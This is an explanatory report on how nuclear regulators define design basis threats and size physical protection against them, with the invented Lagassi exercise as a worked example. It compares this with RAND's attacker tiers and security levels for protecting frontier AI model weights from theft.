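# Design basis threats in nuclear security and attacker tiers for protecting AI model weights

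## What is a design basis threat, and why compare it with protecting AI model weights?

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat, including details such as their weapons, their training and the help they might get from staff. A government body writes the description, and the site's operator designs its barriers, guard force and computer security to stop those attackers. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is responsible for the DBT for civil nuclear plants. The NRC's online glossary entry, *Design-basis threat (DBT)*, summarizes the concept as the type, composition and capabilities of an adversary.

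Developers of artificial intelligence now have a comparable tool. In 2024 RAND, a US research organization, published a scale of five attacker tiers, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states, with a level of protection to match each tier. The aim is to protect model weights, the learned numbers that give an AI model its abilities. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without the company that made it. The scale is mainly for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability.

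### Design basis in engineering

An engineer designing a sea wall chooses how high a wave it must hold back and accepts that a higher one will come over the top. That height is part of the wall's design basis. For US reactors, *§ 50.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines design bases as the functions that a part of the plant must perform and the values that serve as "reference bounds for design". Engineers may take those values from accepted good practice or derive them by analyzing a postulated accident. The NRC's *Design-basis phenomena* lists earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods among the natural hazards that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect public health and safety.

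A great deal depends on the chosen number. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant's designers had built its seawalls for a tsunami of at most 5.5 meters. The first wave on 11 March 2011 had a runup height (the height it reached at its furthest point inland) of 4 to 5 meters, and the walls held it. A second wave arrived about ten minutes later with a runup of 14 to 15 meters. It flooded the site, five of the six reactor units lost all alternating-current power, and the fuel in three of them melted.

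The walls had met their specification, but it was too low. The original designers had relied mainly on historical earthquake records and evidence of recent tsunamis, and Japanese scientists did not regard a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima as credible. Before the accident, the plant's operator, TEPCO, ran a trial calculation using a newer model of the earthquake source and got flood levels similar to those of 2011. TEPCO was still evaluating the result and had added no protection when the tsunami hit. The IAEA concluded that mainly historical data cannot characterize extreme hazards well enough to set a design basis, and that operators need to re-evaluate their plants periodically.

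A design basis therefore sets the limit of what the builder must handle. Anything stronger is beyond the design basis, so someone else has to plan for it or society has to accept the risk.

### When the hazard is a person

Unlike a wave, a human attacker can look for the lowest stretch of a sea wall, come from the landward side, wait for a night when the guard force is understaffed, or pay someone to open the gate. If the operator strengthens one entrance, the attacker can move to another, so the hazard depends partly on the protection itself.

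The IAEA's 2021 guide for governments, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, describes a potential adversary by motivation, intent and capabilities. Motivation might be money, politics, ideology, a grievance or coercion. Intent is what the adversary means to do, such as stealing material, sabotaging a plant or embarrassing the state. Capabilities include the number of people, their weapons, their knowledge of software flaws and their access to the site. The guide also covers insiders (people with authorized access who carry out or help an attack) and what it calls blended attacks, such as an armed intrusion using electronically forged access credentials.

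The current US text, in the eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes such an adversary with a page of attributes rather than one figure like 5.5 meters. The attackers have military training and are willing to kill or be killed. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers. They may come as a single group through one entry point, as several groups through several, or as individuals through separate ones. They have knowledgeable inside help, active or passive. The list also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack. The regulation describes two such threats, one for sabotage and one for theft of nuclear material, in nearly identical words, and gives no number of attackers.

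Past attacks are an even weaker guide here than past waves were at Fukushima, because there may be none to study. The NRC faced this problem in the 1970s. According to the regulator's own account in *Why a Design Basis Threat?* (Burnett, 1988), the Commission had concluded that certain nuclear facilities needed physical security, yet "no credible threat to nuclear facilities existed" against which anyone could design it. Its staff therefore defined a hypothetical attacker after studying the historical record and consulting experts on terrorism, crime and physical security. They chose characteristics that would lead to the desired level of protection when operators designed against them. The NRC's *Threat Assessment* still describes the DBT for sabotage as "a reasonable hypothetical threat".

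This is somewhat circular. If the regulator picks the attacker to get the protection it wants, the attacker cannot also be independent proof that the protection is right. Burnett's answer was that the NRC compared its choice with later research, and that its staff monitored the threat environment every day to keep the baseline reasonable. That partly answers the objection, but a DBT is still closer to a standard than to a forecast. It can be a good standard even if no such attack ever happens, though a bad one can also go unnoticed for decades.

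### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security planners distinguish between threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is who might attack, with what motives, intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability is a weakness in the target that an attacker could use, and consequence is the harm a successful attack would cause. The IAEA asks states to weigh all three, along with how attractive the target is, when they decide where protection should go.

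In an invented example, a storeroom holding a strong radioactive source has a steel door and an alarm, and guards arrive ten minutes after the alarm sounds. A man with hand tools needs twenty minutes to get through the door, so the guards catch him. Two people with explosives get through it in one minute and leave with the source well before the guards arrive. If a technician on the staff switches off the alarm for the first man, the guards are not alerted and he has all night to get through the door.

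The door, alarm, guards and source are the same each time, as is the harm if the source gets out. Whether the room is secure, and how to improve it, depends on who attacks. A thicker door would help against explosives if it held for more than ten minutes. The pair with the technician would just work undisturbed for a few more hours, so the money would be better spent on a rule that nobody may disable an alarm alone. A manager cannot tell whether the present door is excessive or useless until someone specifies the attacker. The model DBT in the IAEA guide has a blank for each detail that changed in the example: the number of attackers, their tools and explosives, and the kind of insider who helps them.

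The state considers the consequences of an attack when deciding how much effort to put into defining the threat. Under the IAEA guide, a full DBT suits the facilities where an attack would do the most harm. For lower-consequence materials, a regulator can write fixed security rules from a representative threat statement, which describes attackers in less detail.

### What model weights are, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

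Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the mathematical parameters that allow it to process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report*), until the output is useful. This is expensive: *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

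A thief avoids that cost. According to RAND, besides the weights the thief needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training. The computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at 2024 prices, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Once the model is running, nothing limits or monitors how the thief uses it.

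Weights do have properties that help a defender. RAND pointed out that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, which makes bulk copying easier to notice or block, and that most uses of a model do not require free access to read the whole file. An AI company's other secrets are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and found them scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas a company can isolate weights as a discrete digital object. In that respect weights are like nuclear material, a small amount of something very valuable that a defender can put behind a perimeter.

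A thief who takes plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, and police may be able to recover the metal. Model weights can be stolen by exfiltration, the copying of data out of a protected system without permission, which leaves the original in place. The best evidence on what happens afterwards comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can fix a closed model for all its users at once, but can't fix copies on other people's machines. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can modify, retrain and redistribute downloaded weights without the developer seeing, and treats release as irreversible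 for that reason. A thief can do the same with stolen weights and has a reason to keep it secret.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its count rests on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues looked for theft and found no confirmed, publicly documented instance as of December 2025, though they note other break-ins at leading AI companies. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none happened, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. Anyone setting a standard for weight security is roughly where the NRC was in the 1970s, with a strong reason to protect something and almost no attacks on it to learn from.

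Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is a separate problem from weight theft. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accuse China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models. Distillation does not require stealing the original weights, so stronger security around them would not stop it.

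### Who bears the harm

If a reactor is sabotaged, the operator loses a plant, but people nearby may lose their homes, as happened after the Fukushima accident, when everyone within 20 kilometers had to leave. The imbalance is greater when nuclear material is stolen, because the operator loses only some fuel while a city may face a bomb. An operator that weighed only its own losses would spend too little on guards, which is the basic argument for having the state describe the attacker that operators must prepare for.

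RAND made a similar argument about AI. Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their models, but if future models pose significant national security risks, public safety is also at stake. One security team's "idiosyncratic view" of the threat could then have effects far outside the company. Bengio and colleagues explain that whoever steals the weights can remove the safeguards, and does not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push legitimate developers towards caution. The developer still has its model and its customers, but has lost some of its lead.

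The parallel is weaker on the size of the harm. Engineers can calculate what a damaged reactor core releases, but RAND called the assessment of large-scale risk from AI models a nascent field, and it limited its scope to models whose weights are critical to secure. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a stolen model would give a thief only months of advantage over models anyone can download, whereas plutonium has no free substitute. These are good reasons to doubt that every frontier model needs the protection of a nuclear site. The comparison is still useful because in both fields a private body guards something whose loss could hurt outsiders, and has to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for.

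### Two methods, four decades apart

DBTs have been part of US regulations since 1979, according to the NRC. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Commission tightened them, first through orders in April 2003 and then through a rule covering multiple coordinated groups, suicide attacks and cyber threats. The IAEA published its first guide to DBTs in 2009. The 2021 revision covers cyber attacks more fully and explains an alternative to the DBT, the representative threat statement. IAEA guidance is not binding, but many states have adopted it in their own rules.

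RAND's work on protecting model weights is much more recent. It published an interim report in 2023 and the full report in 2024, which defines five attacker tiers, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The scale quickly became a common way to measure security. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. That is enough to keep out criminal syndicates, but it will not reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3.

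Whether that rating amounts to a failure depends on which attackers the two companies ought to be able to stop, and the scale does not specify them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state explicitly that their extension of the scale describes the protection an organization would probably need against an adversary of a given capability, but leaves the choice of adversary to others. In nuclear security, the state makes that choice and the operator must accept it. For AI, it is still undecided what kind of attacker a frontier developer should assume, and on whose authority.

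## How does a state derive a design basis threat?

The IAEA's 2021 guide describes five stages. The state assigns roles to its agencies, assesses the threat, turns the assessment into a DBT or a representative threat statement, uses the result to regulate its nuclear sites, and keeps all of it up to date. The IAEA's *Regional Workshop on Threat Assessment and Design Basis Threat* (2025) was a five-day course in Brasília to teach these steps. BAPETEN (2026), Indonesia's nuclear regulator, reports holding a workshop on the same subject with the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

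States normally keep their design basis threats secret, because a description of the attackers a plant can stop also shows what it would take to get past its defenses. Outsiders must rely on the IAEA's guidance, a few official accounts and the fictional countries that trainers use.

### Who takes part

Before collecting threat reports, the state decides which body leads the work and which others contribute. Intelligence services, police, armed forces, the interior and foreign ministries, computer security centers and the nuclear regulator each hold part of the relevant knowledge. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), which the 2021 guide replaced, explained that they have to work closely together because intelligence analysts may know little about reactors and the regulator's staff may never have assessed a threat.

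Operators can also report threats particular to their site and tell the regulator what a proposed DBT would cost and how it would affect operations and safety. Because they pay for much of the protection, they have a reason to argue for a DBT that assumes a weaker attacker, so the IAEA's guidance leaves the final decision to the lead authority.

The NRC followed much the same process when it revised the US DBTs after September 2001. It asked federal, state and local agencies and industry for comments, and reviewed an intelligence analysis of potential adversaries' trends and capabilities. Some of these discussions are open only to people with clearance. The NRC (2026) scheduled a closed meeting for 4 June 2026, with industry representatives among the participants, to discuss the sabotage DBT in light of an executive order on reforming the Commission.

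A lead authority needs independence to overrule the operators. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), the United States had the largest drop in score that the nonprofit has recorded for any country, mainly because the NRC became less independent.

### Weighing the reports

A threat assessment describes who might attack, why, and with what means. It leaves out specific attack scenarios, which operators and regulators develop later from the threat statement.

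Trainees can practice on the raw material in Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise Data Book for the General Hypothetical Facility and PTR Data* (2012), from a US government research laboratory. It is about Lagassi, an invented republic with a nuclear research institute 29 kilometers from its capital. The file on possible attackers includes these reports:

- The authorities seized automatic weapons, explosives and engineering drawings of the institute from a terrorist group's hiding place less than 200 kilometers away. Someone had drawn circles around the reactor and the waste store. Residents thought the group consisted of three to five men.
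- According to national intelligence, terrorist groups in the country work in cells of four to six people.
- Four robbers broke into a bank vault with high explosives from a local army base.
- Unidentified people offered special forces soldiers large sums of money for training.
- Company managers said at a meeting that unnamed groups had offered their employees money to help steal equipment.
- The institute caught an employee stealing equipment, and an inventory showed that several controlled site drawings were missing.

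The IAEA advises analysts to consider a source's trustworthiness and technical expertise, and not to rely on a single source. Police and intelligence services should state how confident they are in the information they supply. By these standards, the seized weapons and drawings are strong evidence because the state holds them. The managers' story is weaker because they were repeating what employees had told them about unidentified people.

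Analysts still need to find out whether the drawings from the hiding place are the ones missing from the institute. If they are, the terrorists probably have a helper on the staff. The IAEA expects that analysis will raise questions like this and that people will have to go back and collect more information.

The bank robbery belongs in the threat assessment even though it did not involve nuclear material, because it shows that somebody in Lagassi can get military explosives and use them to open a vault. The IAEA asks states to consider threats to other critical infrastructure as possible analogues.

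### What goes into the assessment

For each adversary, the analysts fill in as much as they can of a list of 20 attributes. The number of attackers, for example, includes the people who coordinate and support the attack as well as those who carry it out. The entry on explosives covers their type and quantity, whether the group makes its own, and how sophisticated the triggers are. The entry on funding covers its sources, its amount, and how the group gets access to it.

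Analysts list insider help separately, estimating how many insiders there might be, whether they would use violence, and whether they would be passive or active. A passive insider might hand over a floor plan, while an active one might switch off an alarm.

The cyber entry includes knowledge of industrial control systems and computer security measures, skill at tricking staff into revealing information, and the ability to make an attack look like someone else's work. Persistence also matters, because some adversaries plan attacks in several stages over a long period.

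Analysts should also consider credible capabilities that no adversary has demonstrated, which might include tampering with software before a supplier delivers it to the plant. Intelligence is incomplete and threats change, so a security system designed only for known threats might fail against others, much as Fukushima's seawalls failed in 2011 against a tsunami higher than they were designed to stop.

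Analysts can imagine almost any adversary capability, so deciding which to include is difficult. The IAEA limits them to credible ones but offers no test for settling disagreements about what is credible. Analysts have to judge how adversaries might change.

States seem more likely to underestimate cyber threats than to overestimate them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative found that cybersecurity requirements in most countries are outdated, incomplete or untested against current threats. It scores countries partly on whether they consider cyber threats in the national threat assessment or the DBT.

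### Choosing between a DBT and a simpler statement

Once the assessment is finished, the state decides whether a site needs a full DBT. The IAEA recommends considering one for theft of top-category nuclear material and for sabotage that could cause high radiological consequences. Lagassi's institute easily qualifies because one of its vaults holds 23 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 95 percent and 8 kilograms of plutonium.

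A representative threat statement is often enough for less dangerous sites, but the IAEA suggests considering a DBT for them if a known adversary intends to attack, a highly capable adversary has unknown intentions, or the information is too uncertain to rely on. A DBT requires more skill and money from both the regulator and the operator. The IAEA expects the state to find these resources if it concludes that it needs the extra assurance.

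### Screening out the irrelevant attackers

The lead authority develops the DBT in five tasks. It screens the adversaries in the assessment, collates the attributes of those that remain, adjusts them for policy reasons, tailors them to the site, and finalizes the result.

An invented continuation of the Lagassi exercise shows how this works. Suppose police have arrested the bank robbers, and the assessment now describes four adversaries:

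- a terrorist cell of up to six people with automatic weapons, explosives and drawings of the institute
- an unarmed smuggling ring of three people who bribe employees to steal valuable goods, and who have approached a worker at the institute
- an anti-nuclear group whose members have climbed the fences of foreign power plants to hang banners
- a few teenage hackers who defaced the institute's public website with tools they had downloaded.

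The authority first identifies what an attacker would have to steal or damage to cause unacceptable radiological consequences, then checks whether each adversary has the capability to do it.

The hackers do not. They know nothing about reactor controls, and a defaced website does not release radiation. The authority drops them.

The state then considers motivation and intention. The terrorists circled the reactor on a drawing, which is good evidence of intent. The smugglers want money and could look for a buyer for uranium, so the state keeps both groups under consideration.

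The protesters are harder to classify. Some can get over a fence, and the IAEA warns against excluding a highly capable adversary just because it seems to lack a motive. Under the IAEA's 2009 guide, an authority can exclude a group for its motive only if that motive is completely inconsistent with the harm in question and the authority has enough confidence in its information. In the example, the group campaigns to protect people from radiation, its members have acted openly for 20 years, and they have never damaged equipment. The authority excludes them and records its reasons so that it can reconsider if circumstances change, such as if a violent faction breaks away.

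The IAEA requires the authority to ignore existing security measures when it judges what an adversary can do, because the operator might later remove them. The authority therefore could not use the institute's firewall as a reason to drop the hackers.

If the authority excludes every attacker whom the present fence keeps out, the DBT contains no attacker who makes the fence necessary. The institute could then take the fence down to save money and still comply with its DBT, even though the excluded attackers could now walk in. The authority can avoid this by judging attackers as if the fence were not there. Few adversaries will then fail on capability, in line with the expectation in the 2009 guide that only the weakest would drop out at that step.

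### Building an attacker who could exist

After screening, the authority sorts the remaining adversaries into types and describes each type. Attributes define a type, and labels such as "terrorists" or "criminals" are just for convenience. In Lagassi, the cell becomes an armed type and the smuggling ring becomes an unarmed one.

The IAEA requires a combination of attributes that could realistically occur together in one adversary because, as the 2009 guide pointed out, some extreme characteristics may be mutually incompatible. Taking the most dangerous value of every attribute from the two adversaries would produce a heavily armed group whose members are willing to die, are as patient and discreet as smugglers, and want to sell the uranium afterwards. Such a group is unlikely, since people who steal for money usually want to survive, and a ring that depends on a quiet bribe has little reason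 to start a gun battle.

The rule mainly saves money. Protection that could stop the merged attacker would presumably also stop the terrorists and the smugglers, but the institute would be paying for protection against a combined threat that doesn't exist.

Ruling out combinations of attacker attributes as unrealistic is risky, because a combination can seem unrealistic until an attacker has it. The hijackers of September 2001, for example, combined flight training with a willingness to die. A state with poor intelligence has good reason to treat more combinations as realistic.

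### Adjusting for caution and cost

Once it has assessed the evidence, the authority makes policy choices that can make the assumed attacker stronger or weaker.

Conservative assumptions usually make the attacker in a design basis threat stronger. The IAEA gives three reasons for conservatism: the data may be uncertain or open to different interpretations, the protection should remain effective as the threat evolves, and it can be prudent to include capabilities about which there is little or no current intelligence. Public confidence and the worries of neighboring states are also reasons to assume a stronger attacker.

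Cost-benefit analysis can lead the authority to define a weaker attacker in the design basis threat. The authority compares the site's benefit to society with the harm an attack could do and the cost of preventing it. It also considers how the state protects other things that could cause similar harm, such as explosives, chemicals and biological agents, because it would make little sense to protect a reactor far more heavily than an equally dangerous chemical store.

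In the example, the evidence supports a terrorist cell of up to six people. The authority raises the number to ten, because two cells might work together and the reactor will run for decades. The institute objects that stopping ten attackers would require extra guards on every shift, and the finance ministry adds that the money would do more good at the army base that lost the explosives. The authority settles on eight attackers.

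That number does not come from a formula, but it is consistent with open research. Sandia National Laboratories (2022) used four to eight outside attackers when it modeled sabotage of a hypothetical small reactor.

The authority also assumes the cell has malicious software. No report mentions hacking, but the cell appears to be well funded, and anyone with enough money might buy such software.

Cost is the most delicate of these considerations because the people who pay for security could use it to make the attacker seem weaker. The 2009 guide stated that concern about costs must not lead to an understatement of the threat, but could affect whether the state or the operator deals with a particular threat. A ten-person attack would therefore remain in Lagassi's threat assessment, and the state would have to plan for it.

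### Tailoring the attacker to the site

The authority next considers the site's location, design and working practices, along with any local threats. The resulting description can be very specific. In an attacker table from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, the attackers may use anything from bicycles to the site's own forklifts, but no aircraft or boats. After many months of surveillance, they know the facility's layout, security system and operations in full.

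Lagassi's institute lies in semi-arid country, so in the example the authority leaves out boats and assumes that attackers come by road. Because of the missing drawings, it assumes that both types of attacker know the layout. It then invites comments from other agencies and the institute, and makes the final decision. In the format of the IAEA's model table, the finished DBT might look like this:

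| Attribute | Armed | Unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | | |
| Theft | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage | Yes | No |
| **Common attributes** | | |
| Number | 8 | 3 |
| Level of funding | High | High |
| Insider support | Passive, non-violent | Active, non-violent |
| Tactics | Stealth and force | Stealth |
| Planning skills | Diversion, simultaneous attacks by smaller groups, knowledge of the layout | Knowledge of the layout |
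| **Physical attributes** | | |
| Willingness to kill | Yes | No |
| Willingness to die | Yes | No |
| Pathway | Road | Road |
| Weapons | Automatic weapons, side arms | Not applicable |
| Explosives | 20 kg of military high explosive | Not applicable |
| Tools | Power tools, hand tools | Hand tools, tools available on site |
| Technical skills | Explosive breaching, disabling communications lines | Operating facility equipment |
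| Contributing insider | Employee with access to site drawings | Material handler |
| **Cyber attributes** | | |
| Software tools | Standard tools, malware | Standard tools |
| Expertise | Social engineering, commercial tools | Social engineering, knowledge of the institute's IT system |
| Hardware tools | Computers, mobile phones | Computers, mobile phones |
| Ability to influence the supply chain | No | No |
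| Persistence | Long term | Long term |
| Contributing insider | None | Normal user |

A short entry in the table can require expensive protection. The eight armed attackers can blast through a wall, so the institute needs guards who can reach the vault quickly. The smugglers' material handler is allowed in the vault, so walls and guards are little help against that person, and the institute might require two people to be present whenever someone handles uranium. Because the supply chain entry is "no", the institute does not have to check new equipment for tampering, and no other entry will make up for that if the authority has misjudged the threat.

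The next step depends on the type of regulation. Under a performance-based rule, the regulator gives the DBT to the operator, who works out possible attacks and designs protection to defeat them. Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator keeps the threat information to itself and tells the operator which measures to install. States can also combine the two.

### Keeping the DBT up to date

The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat assessment and the DBT regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, using the same process that produced them. A review may end with no changes. Reviewers can use the records of excluded adversaries to check whether the reasons for excluding them still hold.

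Some events call for an earlier review. These include an incident, at home or abroad and nuclear or not, that significantly changes the threat or how people perceive it; a change in law or policy that affects responsibilities; and a change at a site that creates new potential consequences, such as a switch to more highly enriched material. An operator, an agency or a technical support organization can also propose a review.

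Several events in 2026 could prompt a review. Roxey and Sokolski's *Congress must demand that Washington reduce military vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a projectile that destroyed a structure 350 meters from the operating reactor at Iran's Bushehr plant in March, during US and Israeli strikes. In May, a drone launched from Iraq set fire to a generator at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. Neither incident took place in Lagassi, but its authority would have to ask whether "road" is still the right entry for the attackers' pathway. In its 2021 guide, the IAEA already tells states to consider attacks from a distance, including by drone.

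Even a 12-month cycle may be too slow for cyber threats. VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026), an account of a June workshop at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, warns that AI is changing cybersecurity faster than the nuclear industry's traditional regulatory approaches can adapt. States will soon have a chance to respond internationally, because the IAEA is due to revise Information Circular 225, its main recommendations on protecting nuclear material and facilities.

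The IAEA recommends a channel for agencies to share information with each other and with operators about threats that cannot wait for a review. An operator that hears of a new threat informally should report it so that the authorities can judge how credible and urgent it is. States can also define elevated threat levels in advance, each with its own extra security measures.

If Lagassi's intelligence service learned that the cell had recruited four more people, for example, the regulator could declare the next level the same day. The institute would search every vehicle, double its patrols and stop moving uranium between buildings, without first negotiating what to do. If the cell stayed at ten people, the authority would have to reconsider whether eight attackers is still the right number.

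## How is protection sized against the design basis threat?

The finished DBT for Lagassi's institute lists eight armed attackers with 20 kilograms of explosive, but it does not specify how thick the vault door should be or how many guards to hire. Under a performance-based rule, the operator has to work out how such an attack would unfold and design protection that defeats it. The regulator does this work if the rule is prescriptive.

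### The operator's route and the regulator's route

Under a performance-based rule, the operator and the regulator together write attack scenarios from the DBT. In the IAEA's 2021 guide, a scenario sets out the attackers' route, how long each barrier delays them and how likely the site is to detect them. The scenarios should cover every credible combination of the attributes in the DBT, such as an employee who helps a raiding party, or hackers who disable the cameras before a raid. The operator designs protection that works against these scenarios and describes it in a security plan. The site can operate once the regulator has evaluated and approved the plan.

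Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator writes the scenarios itself, based on a representative threat statement. It designs measures for each category of material and type of facility, checks them against the IAEA's recommendations, and issues them as requirements, such as a fence of a certain height or a backup power supply.

States generally reserve performance-based rules for the sites where an attack would do the most harm. They can also vary the type of rule by threat, for example by setting a required outcome for armed raids and listing fixed measures against petty theft.

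The two approaches demand different skills. An inspector can check compliance with fixed rules from a list, such as whether the doors are locked, the entry logs are complete and the walls are thick enough. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) rates this as the cheaper method, but warns that it gives only limited evidence of whether the protection would work. Under a performance-based rule, the operator needs people who can model attacks and test equipment, and the regulator needs staff who can find mistakes in the operator's analysis. A regulator without such staff has little choice but to accept that analysis.

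The United Kingdom has used an outcome-based system since 2017. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation sets the security outcome, and the operator has to show, with arguments and evidence, that it achieves that outcome. *Vulnerability Assessments*, a guide for non-specialists by National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners, recommends a team from several disciplines and a review by people who did not work on the assessment, since a team with conflicting interests might play down weaknesses. The guide also says that a system that prescribes so little is not guaranteed to succeed, because some operators may ignore the regulator's guidance and devise their own method.

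### Detection, delay and response

Whoever does the design, the protection has three jobs: to detect the attackers, delay them, and get enough guards to them in time.

Detection is complete only when someone has recognized the alarm as real. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text for an international training course, calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probabilities that the sensor registers the intruder, that the signal reaches the control room, and that the person there judges it correctly. If each is 0.9, the site detects the intruder about 73 percent of the time.

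Delay is the time attackers need to get through barriers and cross the ground between them. It helps the guards only after detection.

Response time starts with the alarm and includes checking it, calling the guards, and the time they take to collect weapons, travel and get into position. Sandia National Laboratories advises planners to use a time the guards can reliably meet, which will normally be longer than their average.

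To compare ways in, analysts draw the site as layers around the target and list the openings and surfaces in each layer, such as gates, doors, walls and ducts. A path crosses each layer at one of these points, and a typical facility has hundreds of paths. Thieves also have to get out, which multiplies the number of paths. A site can avoid analyzing exit routes by aiming to stop thieves before they remove the material from its place.

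Analysts then judge the whole site by its weakest path because they assume the attackers can identify it. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) describes this assumption as conservative.

### The last useful alarm

An alarm is useful only if the attackers still need more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. The critical detection point is the last detection point on a path where this is true. Analysts find it by adding up the delays backwards from the end of the attack until the total exceeds the response time.

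Suppose that guards at Lagassi's institute need 240 seconds to respond, and that the attackers have power tools but no explosives. The table shows a hypothetical path to the vault, where each sensor goes off when the attackers get through its barrier.

| Step | Time taken | Chance of detection | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the fence | 10 s | 0.5 | 470 s |
| Run to the building | 50 s | 0 | 420 s |
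| Force the outer door | 60 s | 0.8 | 360 s |
| Break into the vault | 300 s | 0 | 60 s |
| Collect the uranium | 60 s | 0 | 0 s |

The outer door is the critical detection point, because an alarm there leaves the guards two minutes to spare. With an alarm only from inside the vault, the guards would arrive three minutes after the attackers had collected the uranium.

The probability of interruption is the chance that the guards reach the attackers in time. If D₁ to Dₙ are the chances of detection at each point up to and including the critical one, then:

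Probability of interruption = 1 − (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × … × (1 − Dₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one sensor misses the attackers. At the institute, the fence sensor misses half the time and the door sensor one time in five, so both miss with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The probability of interruption is therefore 0.90. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) gave an early method for estimating this probability on a hand-held programmable calculator.

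The guards still have to win. The probability of neutralization is the chance that, having reached the attackers, they capture or kill them or drive them off. The overall result is:

System effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

If the guards would win eight times in ten, effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72, so an attack like this one would fail about 72 times in 100.

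The 0.72 figure does not include the likelihood of an attack. Whether it is good enough depends on the acceptable level of performance, which the IAEA expects the state to specify along with the threat. A severe DBT with a low performance requirement could lead to weaker protection than a modest DBT with a high one.

### How the attacker's attributes change the result

The Lagassi authority's DBT includes explosives. Suppose explosives cut the time needed to break into the vault from 300 seconds to 120. An alarm at the outer door now leaves only 180 seconds, too little time for the guards to respond, so the critical detection point moves back to the fence. The probability of interruption drops to 0.5 and effectiveness to 0.40, although the sensors and guards have not changed.

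The number of attackers mainly affects whether the guards win the fight. Sandia National Laboratories' simple model estimates the guards' chance of winning, called the probability of neutralization, from the numbers, weapons and arrival times on each side. If ten attackers came instead of eight, that probability might fall from 0.8 to 0.6. A larger group could also carry more tools and so shorten the delay.

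An active insider mostly affects detection. A technician who switches off the door sensor reduces its chance of detecting an intruder from 0.8 to zero. A passive insider who only hands over drawings doesn't change any individual number in the analysis, but makes the attackers more likely to find the weakest path.

| Attackers | Interruption | Neutralization | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with power tools | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
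| Eight with explosives | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Ten with power tools | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Eight with power tools, and an insider who disables the door sensor | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Explosives and the insider happen to produce the same score, but a stronger vault door would help only against the explosives.

A faster tactic can make attackers more likely to be interrupted. In one of Sandia National Laboratories' examples, attackers force their way through an outer door in 84 seconds, with a 0.6 chance of detection, and the probability of interruption for the whole path is 0.64. If they use a stolen credential instead, they get through in 20 seconds, but the chance of detection there rises to 0.9 and the probability of interruption to 0.91. The time saved at the door did not help them because the guards had enough time to respond after that point in either case.

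The calculation also lets the operator compare remedies. The institute could get back to 0.72 against attackers with explosives in any of these ways:

- station guards closer, so that they arrive in under 180 seconds
- strengthen the vault so that it holds for more than 60 seconds longer
- replace the fence sensor with one that detects attackers nine times in ten.

A better sensor on the outer door would be a waste of money, because its alarm would still come too late.

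Before choosing the cheapest remedy, the institute has to check the other paths. If a route over the roof has a probability of interruption of 0.7, the institute's overall effectiveness is only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 however much it spends on the fence, and the roof would be the next thing to fix.

### Where the numbers can mislead

The multiplication in the last step is a simplification. Sandia National Laboratories used it in the course with a crude estimate of the guards' chances, but called the method "now-discredited" and explained that practising analysts simulate a detailed attack instead. One problem is that the two probabilities are not independent. Guards who arrive with five seconds to spare are in a worse position than guards who have had two minutes to take cover, but the formula counts both as an interruption.

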